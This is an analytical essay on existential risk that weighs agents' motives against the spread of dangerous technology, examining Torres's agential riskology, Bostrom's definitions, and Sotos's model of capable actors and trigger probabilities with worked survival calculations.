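# Agents' motives and dangerous technology in estimates of existential risk: which matters more

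## Agents, technologies and the question of which matters more

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. A few of the possible causes are natural, such as an asteroid impact, but most of those that worry researchers are human-made, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and weapons that nobody has built yet. A human-made catastrophe requires both a technology able to cause it and someone to set that technology off, on purpose or by mistake. Scholars in existential risk studies, the small academic field that studies these events, have written a great deal about the technologies and much less about the people who might use them. Whether this emphasis is right affects what should be done, because controlling a technology is very different from changing the people who might use it.

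### What counts as a catastrophe

The usual starting point is the definition in *Existential Risks* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), which calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On Bostrom's account, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, and neither would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could recover from either. Some readers find this perverse. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition sets the bar unnecessarily high and puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category.

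Sources on this subject define existential risk differently, so anyone comparing them has to check which outcomes each one counts. The existential-risk scholar Émile P. Torres, whose work started the debate over agents, follows Bostrom's definition but divides it into two kinds of risk. In *Agential Risks* (Torres 2016), an extinction risk ends the species, while a stagnation risk leaves survivors in irreversible deprivation, perhaps living like present-day North Koreans or people of the Paleolithic. Torres defines stagnation broadly enough to include al-Qaeda imposing its version of Sharia on the whole world.

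Bostrom later used a much lower threshold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he wrote about "civilizational devastation", which means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (over a billion people) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. He chose the lower threshold because he was asking when a danger would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance, and something well short of extinction is enough for that.

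The physician John Sotos uses the most unusual endpoint, in a study of how long technological civilizations in the galaxy tend to last. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) defines a civilization as finished once it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. Many people might still be alive at that point, since the breakdown of critical infrastructure could be enough to end communication. Sotos notes that the same model works with complete extinction as the endpoint. It generalizes an earlier model by Cooper, in which humanity counted as extinct once fewer than 4,000 people remained.

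These definitions differ so much that a probability estimated for one endpoint is little guide to the probability of another. For example, a pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would be devastation by Bostrom's 2019 definition but not an existential catastrophe by his 2002 definition. A permanent worldwide tyranny that kept the economy running would be an existential catastrophe by Torres's definition and Bostrom's 2002 definition. But it would not meet the 2019 thresholds for devastation, and it would not count in Sotos's model as long as radio transmitters stayed on.

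How much motives matter also depends on which outcome is being estimated. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, points out that far more actors might start a global disaster than would want to cause human extinction. North Korea might start a nuclear war, and Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty to use weapons of mass destruction against the West, but both wanted their own side to survive. Ordinary political hatred and ambition can therefore motivate a catastrophe defined as the loss of 15 per cent of humanity, but hardly anybody has a motive to cause extinction deliberately.

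### Agents, tools, terror and error

The terms used here come from Torres, who defines a tool as any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. An agent is any entity able to choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, so a state can be an agent and so could a sufficiently capable machine. Torres's central claim is that, with perhaps one or two exceptions, a tool is dangerous only when paired with an agent, a pairing called the agent-tool coupling. A missile, for example, needs someone to launch it. When the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016) announced the *Agential Risks* paper, it gave the example of a person with a gun to their head. That person could study the gun's power and the speed of its bullets, but would also want to know what the gunman wants, how unstable he is and what might make him shoot.

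Agents bring to the coupling a disposition, meaning a standing tendency to act in certain ways. It includes values and motives, but also carefulness, because people can end the world without wanting to. Torres borrows from the astronomer Martin Rees and others a distinction between terror, where the agent means to cause the catastrophe, and error, where the agent causes it by mistake. The two differ only in the agent's intention and can have the same result.

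Errors are easy to find in the record. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) mentions instrument failures and misread data that brought the world close to nuclear war. In another case, a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Sotos cites a worldwide pandemic caused by an organism that had been kept in a laboratory. None of these errors came anywhere near causing extinction, so they are evidence that competent institutions make mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often a mistake would be fatal.

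Torres thinks that many more agents could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would do so deliberately. Some cases could involve both intent and accident. A doomsday cult preparing a pathogen for a chosen day might accidentally release it early. A government might launch enough missiles to win a war, but miscalculate and cause a nuclear winter that kills its own population and everyone else. Bostrom had similarly argued in 2002 that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a risk of accidental war, and that a state may sometimes gain an advantage by making its own weapons less safe, because a threat partly outside its control is more frightening.

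Agents can affect existential risk through their errors as well as their motives. Torres sees no sign that good moral character makes people less accident-prone, so a world of kind people could still be prone to accidents. Someone could therefore accept that agents matter enormously and still doubt that their motives do.

### The complaint of 2016

The academic field was about fourteen years old when Torres raised these issues. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) dates its beginning to Bostrom's 2002 article, with some earlier discussion in 1955 and 1996. According to Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, the first wave of the field grew out of techno-utopianism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. That may help explain why the early scholars, who were already thinking about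 technology, sorted dangers by technology.

Torres argued in an online article in February 2016, and at greater length that August, that this literature described the dangerous technologies in detail but hardly described the people who might use them. It mentioned "psychopaths", "hate groups", "terrorists" and "malevolent governments" without explaining how they differ. Torres compared this to warning that future technologies could annihilate humanity without saying which ones or how, and proposed a new subfield called agential riskology as the remedy. *who shapes global risk*, a later survey on an effective altruism forum, lists two papers that Torres published in 2018 as major early works in the subfield. Torres (2023) reassessed the framework in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*.

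The February article cites Bostrom's 2002 paper as an example of scholars "focusing exclusively on technology", a description that is about half right.

Torres is correct that Bostrom says little about the agents who might cause a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might create a doomsday virus. Elsewhere he expects dangerous nanotechnology to reach "rogue nations", hate groups and eventually lone psychopaths. He does not say what any of them would want, how many there are, or why a tyrant would choose a weapon that kills his own subjects. He briefly mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children, and says this is unlikely to happen.

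"Exclusively" is wrong, though, because Bostrom also considers agents' intentions and values. He ranks the ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which somebody releases tiny self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere, comes first, and accidental misuse of the same robots comes sixth. The two entries differ only in intention, a distinction Torres drew fourteen years later between terror and error. Bostrom also discusses arms races, in which two rivals can both have strong incentives to strike first even if neither wants the world to end. Several of his other scenarios depend on somebody's values, such as those in which a world government has mistaken religious or ethical convictions, or a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind.

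Bostrom's paper does not treat agents as something to investigate or change. He imagines that designs for a destructive nanobot have become available, and predicts that sooner or later somebody would build and release one. He does not ask who, because he thinks that with enough access there will always be someone. His policy advice is therefore mostly about technology, such as slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. He calls peace and international cooperation "obviously worthy goals", but observes in a footnote that a million dollars would go a very long way in research on existential risk and would make almost no difference if spent on world peace. At least part of what Torres took for an oversight was therefore a judgement about where money does some good.

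### Two positions

Torres gave agents more weight during 2016. In February Torres called them "just as important" as technologies, in August said they deserved "equal consideration", and in December wrote in the *Bulletin* that they mattered as much as dangerous technologies "or perhaps even more". The main argument is that a poorly armed world of violent people seems more dangerous than a well-armed world of peaceful ones. A second, practical argument is that knowing people's motives could help security agencies guess which weapons would appeal to them. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, for example, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out.

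The opposing position is that technology matters more, because it changes much faster than people do. People today have much the same nature as people 30,000 years ago, and nobody expects them to evolve new traits in the next few decades, but their weapons have changed beyond recognition. History seems to support this position. Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very rare comet or asteroid strike. Murderous people existed long before then but had no means of killing everybody, which suggests that the new danger comes from technology. Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a reason to think this will continue: in any large population, a few people (he calls them the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

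The clearest statement of the point about 30,000 years is in Torres's *Bulletin* article, a few paragraphs after the claim that agents may matter more. Torres writes that this point makes studying technology "much more important", then replies that studying the human side can still suggest new ways to reduce the risk. The wording leaves it unclear whether Torres accepts the point or is only voicing it for a sceptical reader. Either way, the reply supports studying the human side but does not show that it matters more than technology.

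Torres has a better answer in the August paper. The number of people with catastrophic aims depends on circumstances, so it can change within a few years even if human nature is stable. Apocalyptic movements tend to appear when societies are under severe stress, and Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to cause a lot of it. The example is Syria, where on Torres's reading of a 2015 study, climate change worsened a drought that contributed to a civil war, during which the Islamic State built up its strength. This is a single case with a long causal chain, and it concerns a group that Torres elsewhere says would defeat its own purposes by using weapons of total destruction. Still, it shows that "people don't change" is too hasty a claim. Torres also argues that if the share of extremists stays fixed while the population grows, there will be more extremists. This argument helps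 the other side more, because the number of extremists rises without any change in motives.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are asking different questions. Torres compares worlds to ask how dangerous a world would be if its people were very different, while the historical argument is about why this world became more dangerous than it used to be. Both sides could be right. A house fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a match, but nobody explains a rise in arson by the oxygen, because the oxygen was always there. If dispositions have also always been there, they help to determine the level of risk, while technology accounts for the rise. Someone deciding what to fund has a third question, which is whether an intervention would change dispositions or technology, and by how much.

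### Counting actors and counting chances

Sotos's model assigns a quantity to each side of the question. E is the number of capable actors, meaning the people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization. P, the trigger probability, is the chance that a given actor sets it off in any one year. Broadly, E describes the technology and how available it is, while P describes the psychology and sociology of those who have it.

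An actor counts towards E only if it can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Although designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, Sotos puts E for the present-day Earth at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. P is a single number that covers both deliberate and unintended use of the weapon, for reasons that Sotos says include greed, hate, stupidity, gullibility, mental illness and ineptitude.

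E and P correspond only roughly to technology and agents, respectively. Sotos's list of reasons also includes design that is not fail-safe, which is a fault in a machine but still raises P. Good defences lower E because they can stop an attack that would otherwise end a civilization. But somebody has to decide in time to use them, and Sotos accepts that this gives E a small psychological component.

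## How the number of capable actors and their motives combine

Combining E and P takes only the ordinary rule for independent chances. If one actor has a chance P of ending civilization in a given year, the chance that civilization gets past that actor is 1 − P. With two actors who decide independently, both have to hold back, and the chance of that is (1 − P)². With E actors it is (1 − P)^E. Each further year multiplies in the same factor again, so the chance of surviving y years is

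(1 − P)^(Ey).

The exponent counts actor-years. A hundred actors over ten years are as dangerous as ten actors over a hundred.

When P is small, 1 − P is very close to e^(−P), so the chance of survival is close to e^(−λ), where λ = E × P × y. λ is the average number of triggers we would expect if the world could carry on after each one, so it can be larger than one. At λ = 1, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent. It falls to one half when λ reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, so the median lifetime of a civilization is about 0.7/(E × P) years. The mean is longer, close to 1/(E × P) years, because a few lucky civilizations last for a very long time.

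Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, considers 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilization, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilization's median lifetime is then 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists, it is 23 years.

In this formula, the same proportional change in E or P has the same effect on the median lifetime. Halving either the number of capable actors (E) or the chance that each of them acts (P) doubles it. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to rank technology above motives or the reverse. Any ranking has to depend on how much E and P have changed or could change.

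### From Cooper's simulation to Sotos's formula

Cooper built an earlier, more complicated model in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. Cooper argued that any species with the computers to build rockets will almost immediately use them to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will die out when an individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper simulated a population of 10 billion in which each person has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a pathogen, and each release kills about half of the population. Sotos reports that such a species lasts 8,000 years on average before it drops below 4,000 people.

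Eight thousand years is a surprisingly long time for the species to last, given the inputs. If each of ten billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance of attacking each year, there are about a thousand attacks a year. If any one attack were enough to cause extinction, the median lifetime would be about six hours. The species lasts much longer because each attack instead kills half the population, and with it half of the potential attackers. The first few halvings take hours or days, but once only 10,000 people remain, the next attack is about a thousand years away. A rough calculation on the same rules, ignoring births, gives an average of about 4,000 years to extinction, with fewer than 40,000 people alive for more than nine-tenths of that time. A society that depends on radio transmitters and power stations would probably have collapsed within weeks, so the 8,000-year figure is a poor guide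 to how long civilization would last.

Sotos dropped the population count, so a single trigger ends the civilization. Only the number of capable actors (E) and the probability per year that each one sets off the trigger (P) then matter. With two leaders, a median lifetime of 1,000 years requires a P of at most 0.00035, or roughly 1 in 2,900. With 10,000 actors and a P of 1 in 10 million, the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years. With a million actors and a P of 1 in a billion, the median lifetime is about 700 years.

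The 1 per cent risk and the 700-year median are points on the same curve, since E × P is 0.001 per year in both cases. They can seem like different findings because one sounds worrying and the other fairly comfortable. It is best to work out E × P before comparing results from this model.

### Who counts as capable

Sotos concluded that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. The conclusion depends heavily on E, the number of capable actors, which nobody has measured. As a stand-in, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. About 1.56 million names appeared on papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more.

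Authorship is poor evidence that somebody could end civilization. Papers in this field list statisticians, clinicians who supplied samples and heads of laboratories who may not have done an experiment in years. Even a skilled experimenter may know how to do only one step of a long process. Publication records also don't show who could deliver the weapon, as E requires. The count misses people who don't publish, such as those in secret state programmes, but the overcount is probably much larger.

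The 2021 essay considers the objection that an attacker would need a lot of money as well as knowledge. Sotos therefore tried counting rich people and families instead, using a list of the world's billionaires. The table shows how much the choice of whom to count matters when P is fixed at one in a million per year. Sotos gives the medians of 3.8 and 251 years, and the others follow from the same formula.

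| Stand-in for capable actors | Number | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of at least one paper on genetic techniques | 1.56 million | 5 months |
| Authors of five or more | 180,000 | 3.8 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 3,000 years |
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | 29,000 years |

The historical record allows a crude test of these numbers. Nearly eleven years have passed since the end of 2015. If all 1.56 million authors had been capable, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the chance of surviving those years would have been about 1 in 20 million, so that combination is not believable. With 180,000 capable authors, the chance would have been about 14 per cent, which is low, but survival could easily have been luck. However, Sotos thinks one in a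 million is probably too low for people who know how to end civilization. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of surviving this long with 180,000 capable authors would have been less than 1 in 200 million.

One objection to this test is that only survivors can carry it out, so a good record is partly guaranteed. The objection is weaker for Sotos's endpoint, the end of civilization, than for extinction, because many people could survive to notice it. If attempts had been frequent, some would also have visibly failed.

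The larger problem is that the survival record bears only on the product E × P. The record would look the same whether hardly anyone is capable or hundreds of thousands are and almost none of them has had the motive or made the fatal mistake. These two explanations have very different implications for policy. If few people are capable, the spread of technology could soon end the record of survival, whereas if many already are, human dispositions have provided most of the protection. Whether people with the skill tend to lack the intent is a question for psychology and criminology.

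The formula does show how restrained each actor would have to be if E were large. For a median lifetime of 1,000 years, 180,000 capable actors would each need a P of about 1 in 260 million per year, which is 90,000 times lower than two national leaders would each need.

### When some actors are more dangerous than others

The calculations so far give every actor the same P, but people obviously differ. In an appendix to the 2021 essay, Sotos shows that if no actor's P is above about 0.1, only the sum of all the Ps matters, so an actor three times as dangerous as the rest can count as three actors. This approximation has an error of about 5 per cent at a P of 0.1, and the error shrinks quickly below that.

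A single dangerous actor can therefore add more risk than many others combined. For the 2,755 billionaires, Sotos calculates that if one of them had a 15 per cent chance per year of ending civilization, the median lifetime would fall from 251 years to 4.2. That person would add more than fifty times as much risk as all the others together.

The same point weakens another of Sotos's arguments, that the overall risk comes mainly from whichever technology the most people can trigger. This follows only if P is about the same for every technology. Two leaders, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a civilization-ending war in a given year, would add as much risk as 20,000 biologists at one in a million each.

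Even when the average P stays fixed, the chance of survival depends on how alike the actors' motives are. Suppose 1,000 actors each make one decision, and the average chance of choosing destruction is 0.001. The expected number of triggers is one however the chances are distributed, but the chance of survival can be anywhere from zero to almost one.

| The 1,000 actors | Chance that nobody acts |
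|---|---|
| All have a chance of 0.001 | 37% |
| Ten have a chance of 0.1, the rest have none | 35% |
| Two have a chance of 0.5, the rest have none | 25% |
| Exactly one is a certain destroyer | 0% |
| Each has a separate 0.1% chance of being a certain destroyer | 37% |
| All share the same chance, equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019 | 53% |
| There is a 0.1% chance that all are destroyers, otherwise none is | 99.9% |

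Sotos claims that spread in P always lowers survival. The first four rows, where the differences between the actors are known, fit this claim because survival falls as the danger becomes concentrated in fewer people. Survival depends on the product of the actors' chances of holding back, and numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal. With two actors, for instance, chances of 0.5 and 0.5 multiply to 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.09.

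*The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews a theorem by Hoeffding which implies that, for independent events with a fixed average chance, the total number of events varies most when every chance is the same. If all 1,000 actors are alike, there will sometimes be two or three would-be destroyers and sometimes none. Civilization survives when there are none, and the extra destroyers make no difference because it can only end once. With a single certain destroyer, there is always exactly one trigger. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) shows that if the expected number of events is a whole number m, the chance of fewer than m events is highest when all the chances are equal. Here m is one, so the chance of no trigger, and therefore of survival, is highest when all the actors are alike.

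Known differences between actors lower the chance of survival only slightly unless somebody is very dangerous. Putting all of the risk on ten people out of a thousand lowers it by only two percentage points. According to Tang and Tang, the approximation behind the shortcut e^(−λ) works well if the sum of the squared chances is much smaller than the sum of the chances. With 1,000 identical actors the two sums are 0.001 and 1, so the shortcut is very accurate. With a single actor who is certain to cause destruction, both sums are 1, and the shortcut gives a 37 per cent chance of survival when the true figure is zero.

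### When nobody knows how dangerous people are

The last three rows of the table do not fit Sotos's claim, because their spread comes from uncertainty about what the actors are like.

Suppose 1,000 people each make one decision about whether to cause a catastrophe. The chance of survival is 37 per cent whether each has a separate 0.1 per cent chance of being a fanatic who is certain to do it or each is an ordinary person with a 0.1 per cent chance of doing it. The two cases differ if the same people decide once a year for ten years. If they are all ordinary, survival falls to about 0.005 per cent. If the danger comes only from fanatics, survival stays at 37 per cent, because any fanatics will act in the first year and a world that gets through that year is safe from this group. So if a few people have fixed destructive motives and everyone else has none, a long period without catastrophe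 is evidence that the people already capable are not destructive. It is weaker evidence about people who become capable later.

The effect is stronger when all the actors share an unknown value. In the final row, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all the actors are destroyers, and otherwise none are. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand triggers still averages to one trigger, but in 999 cases out of a thousand nothing happens. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) makes the same point about aliens with a coin toss that decides whether there are many civilizations or none. The average number of civilizations is large, even though half the time the sky is empty.

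Shared uncertainty also raises the chance of survival when it is more moderate than an artificial all-or-nothing split. If the shared chance is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019, survival is 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when everyone knows it is 0.001. Each further increase in the shared chance reduces survival by less, because survival cannot fall below zero, so the lower value raises the average more than the higher value reduces it.

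Uncertainty about P is mostly of this shared kind. Nobody knows whether the typical capable biologist's P is one in a million or one in a billion per year, and a mistake about one biologist would probably be a mistake about nearly all of them. A forecaster who puts the average P into the formula will therefore overstate the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 capable actors, and P is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion. Using the average P gives an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe within 50 years. Calculating the risk for each value and then averaging the results gives 35 per cent, which is still very high. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that P is 1 in 100,000, and research that ruled out this value would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent.

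Shared differences also weaken a conclusion that Sotos draws about other planets. After 80 times the median lifetime, the number of civilizations would have halved 80 times, leaving about one in 10²⁴. Sotos considers this enough to explain why no aliens have been seen. But the calculation gives every civilization the same median. If one in a thousand were so peaceful, or so good at policing itself, that its E × P was close to zero, about one in a thousand would still be there.

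### Relaxing the assumptions

The survival formula assumes that actors decide independently. If their decisions are positively correlated and each actor's own chance stays the same, survival is more likely than the formula suggests, for the same reason as in the all-or-nothing case. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) apply a formula of the same form to people with good intentions. Several agents each estimate whether an initiative would benefit the world, and any one of them can go ahead alone. If each has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful initiative to be good, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, p is about 16 per cent, and with four agents the chance that somebody acts is about one half. If the agents all relied on the same estimate, adding more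 of them would not change this chance, because they would all be right or all be wrong.

The things that make people act alike often also make them more dangerous. An extremist movement that wins over a hundred biologists links their decisions, but it also raises P for each of them, and the higher P could easily outweigh any benefit from the correlation. Dependence can also make survival less likely than the formula gives, if one actor holding back made another more likely to act. In the extreme case, exactly one person in 1,000 is certain to be a destroyer, so ruling out 999 of them proves that the remaining one is the destroyer.

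Sotos holds E and P fixed over time, although the worry about biotechnology is that E is growing. With 10,000 actors and a P of 1 in 10 million, the median lifetime is about 700 years. If E doubles every ten years and P does not change, the median falls to about 56 years. If E instead stays at 10,000 and P halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time is only about 1.4 per cent. Over the long run, whether E × P rises or falls matters much more than a small change in its starting value.

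Each new actor with the same P adds the same one in a million to the annual risk, but growth in E can look harmless if one watches only the median lifetime. Sotos calculates that adding one actor to 3,000 shortens the median by 28 days, and adding one to 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours. The second loss is smaller because the median has already fallen from 231 years to 23. The essay uses these figures to argue that a superintelligent machine would add little risk to a world where many humans could already end civilization, but a machine with the same P would add as much annual risk there as in a world with fewer such actors.

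In Sotos's model, every attempt by a capable actor succeeds. If only one attempt in ten worked and the failures changed nothing, the median lifetime would be ten times longer. Failures would probably change the risk, but it is hard to say in which direction. A failed attack that killed a million people might lead governments to restrict access and watch laboratories more closely, which would lower E and perhaps P, but it might also show imitators that such an attack was possible. The model also leaves out the danger that several attacks civilization could survive separately might destroy it if they came close together. Cooper's simulation allows for such cumulative damage.

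Better defences would lower E, making survival more likely than one would forecast from today's number of capable actors. Sotos doubts that defence will keep up, because a microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure and an attacker needs only one method, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. If that is right, E could rise even if nobody learns new skills.

The risk from many attackers depends on whether a defence's failures are independent, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose ten attackers each make one attempt. If a defence has a separate 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of stopping all ten is 35 per cent. If it has a 90 per cent chance of working against every attempt and otherwise works against none, the chance of stopping all ten is 90 per cent. Both defences let through one attack on average.

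## Thought experiments that compare two worlds

Torres argued for the importance of agents mainly by comparing imagined worlds that differ in both technology and inhabitants. The three versions of this comparison, all from 2016, differ in their details and in the conclusions they can support.

In the February version, Torres writes in a single sentence that a world of "perfectly moral beings" with highly dangerous technologies might well survive, while warlike beings with only one such technology could destroy themselves early in their history. By August, Torres had turned this into a comparison of worlds X and Y. World X contains many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its dominant species is peaceable and compassionate and almost never resorts to violence. World Y contains only one such technology and a species of "bellicose, warmongering organisms". Torres concludes that X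 is extremely safe and that Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, although X would seem far more dangerous to anyone who looked only at the technologies.

The December version compares worlds A and B, and adds a difference in how many people can use the weapons. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and virtually every citizen can use them. World B has one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population can use it. However, "peaceniks" live in A and "psychopaths" live in B, so Torres judges B the riskier place to live.

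A and B are the more useful pair because they specify who has access to dangerous technology. A hundred doomsday weapons locked in one vault are probably less dangerous than a single kind that every household has. X and Y differ only in how many kinds of dangerous technology exist, which may hardly affect the risk. Sotos's model counts somebody who can already end civilization as one capable actor, so a second weapon adds risk only if it makes that person more likely to use one of them. It might, by giving them more ways to have an accident or a weapon better suited to their aims.

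Torres draws a modest conclusion from A and B, that an accurate estimate of the risk has to consider both the agents and their tools. Assigning numbers to the two worlds supports this conclusion, but not the article's stronger claim that agents may matter more than technologies.

### Numbers for worlds A and B

Suppose that both worlds have the same number of people and that the risk depends on E × P. World A has four times as many capable people as B, so B is riskier only if its capable people are, on average, more than four times as likely to set off a catastrophe. The difference between psychopaths and peaceniks is presumably much larger than that. If A had ten kinds of weapon and each added a separate chance of catastrophe, B's capable people would need to be more than forty times as dangerous per weapon, which still seems easy to believe.

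But A can be much safer than B and still be a terrible place to live. The table gives the median survival time of each world if it has 8 billion people.

| World | People with access | P per person per year | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion | 1 in a trillion | 87 years |
| A | 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 32 days |
| B | 2 billion | 1 in a trillion | 350 years |
| B | 2 billion | 1 in a billion | 4 months |
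| B | 2 billion | 1 in a million | 3 hours |

If P is one in a billion for a peacenik and one in a million for a psychopath, Torres is right that A is the better choice, but its people would probably still die within weeks.

For median survival to reach 100 years, P in world A has to be below about one in a trillion per person per year, or roughly 1 in 14 billion over an eighty-year life. An ordinary peaceful population would far exceed that limit. If A had only one murderer a year for every million people, which is a very low rate, there would still be 8,000 murderers a year, all with access to weapons that could destroy the world. If one murderer in 10,000 chose such a weapon, the median survival time would be about ten months. For the median to reach a century, fewer than one murderer in a million could choose one.

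A's people must also be gentle almost without exception, not just on average. The 100-year median requires a total risk of no more than about 0.7 per cent per year, summed over everybody. A single person with a 1 per cent chance per year of using a weapon would exceed this limit even if the other 8 billion could harm no one. Torres writes that if humanity could create a population like A's, it "wouldn't matter much" whether advanced technologies became widely available. That would be true only if almost nobody in it were dangerous and its members hardly ever made a fatal mistake.

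Even psychopaths might not use the weapon on purpose. In the August paper, Torres imagines a future in which every person on Earth can reach a "doomsday button", and asks who would press it. Someone who meant to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and place no value on their own survival. Most psychopaths would not meet both conditions, because being callous or violent does not make a person suicidal. A psychopath might still cause a permanent collapse of civilization, which the attacker could survive, or might use the weapon for blackmail and lose control of it.

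Torres suggests that the greatest danger in World Y is terror, whereas in World X it is error. But a warlike species presumably fights to win, so it seems more likely to destroy itself by misjudging how much damage its weapon would do than on purpose, and that would also be an error. Y could still be much more dangerous than X, since a species that fights constantly has more opportunities to miscalculate.

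### The same people with different access

Worlds A and B show that technology alone does not determine the risk of catastrophe, but not that motives matter more than technology in the actual world, because the two worlds differ almost as much as possible in motives and only fourfold in access. Peaceniks and psychopaths are near opposite ends of the range of human character. Access is extremely high whether everyone has it or only a quarter of the population does, given that Sotos puts the present number of capable actors at about two.

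Suppose that only two of B's psychopaths could use its weapon, while all 8 billion people in A could use theirs and had a P of one in a trillion. B would then be riskier only if each psychopath were more than 4 billion times as dangerous as the average person in A, which means a chance of more than 1 in 250 per year. Two psychopaths with a doomsday weapon might well be that dangerous, but B is no longer obviously the worse world.

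Another pair of worlds makes technology look decisive. Worlds C and D have the same kind of people, so P is the same in both, but two people can end civilization in C and a million can in D.

| P per capable person per year | Median survival in C | Median survival in D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,900 | 1,000 years | 18 hours |
| 1 in a million | 350,000 years | 8 months |
| 1 in a billion | 350 million years | 700 years |

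Someone who studied only the inhabitants would judge C and D equally safe, but the expected number of triggers per year is 500,000 times as high in D. If A and B proved that agents matter more than technology, C and D would prove the opposite by the same reasoning. In each pair, the author determined the answer by choosing which factor to vary widely.

Sotos bases the figure of a million capable people on a future in which hospitals routinely employ people to write genetic programs for individual patients and deliver them in viruses, for example to treat cancer. If the whole world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, it would have about 200,000, with perhaps a million people doing this work. If all of them could end civilization, P would have to be below one in a billion per year to keep the risk under 1 per cent over ten years. Sotos calls this "perhaps an impossibility,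 given human nature". The scenario is speculative, and there is no reason to assume that everyone who can make a medical treatment could also make and spread a civilization-ending weapon. But it shows how access could grow by a factor of hundreds of thousands while the people stayed much the same.

The IEET's example of a person held at gunpoint has the same limitation as A and B. The gun is already pointing at the victim's head, so the main unknown is whether the gunman will fire. The speed of the bullets hardly matters, because almost any shot at that range could kill. But if a man who has sworn to kill somebody reaches into his coat, his victim already knows the motive and urgently needs to know whether he has a gun.

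Existential risk includes situations of both kinds. The American and Russian leaders already have their arsenals, so much of the uncertainty about nuclear war is about what would make them launch. For an engineered pathogen that nobody has yet made, a forecaster also needs to know how many people, if any, could make it. The IEET used the gunman example to argue that scholars should spend at least as much time on agents as on tools. That advice is more convincing for nuclear war than for a weapon that may never exist.

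### What "matters more" could mean

Lawyers have a similar problem when they divide responsibility for a harm that had several causes. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines what it can mean to say that one cause was more important than another. Applied to technology and motives, "more important" has at least five meanings, and the answer can depend on which one is used.

Someone might mean that the risk responds more strongly to a small change in one factor than in the other. The usual measure of this is elasticity, the percentage change in risk produced by a 1 per cent change in a factor. The chance of at least one trigger is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is E × P × the number of years. A small proportional rise in E raises λ by the same proportion, and this raises the risk by λe^(−λ) times that proportion. Dividing by the risk itself gives the elasticity:

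λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)) = λ / (e^λ − 1).

Since P enters λ in exactly the same way as E, it has exactly the same elasticity.

| λ | Risk | Elasticity of risk to E or to P | Risk after halving E or P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.58 | 39% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 | 92% |

Elasticity therefore cannot rank either E or P above the other at any level of risk. It does show that small changes to either affect the risk much less when catastrophe is already almost certain. Torres gives an example with a λ of 5, in which 500 people each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of accidentally pushing a doomsday button. If 1 per cent fewer people had a button, the risk would fall by only about 0.03 per cent. The chance of survival would rise by about 5 per cent, from 0.67 per cent to 0.71 per cent.

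Even when the elasticities for E and P are equal, the risk can be more sensitive to technology than to motives, because P also includes accidents. If nine out of ten triggers would be accidental, a 1 per cent fall in the rate of deliberate triggers would lower P by only 0.1 per cent, so the risk would be ten times as sensitive to the number of capable actors as to hostile motives.

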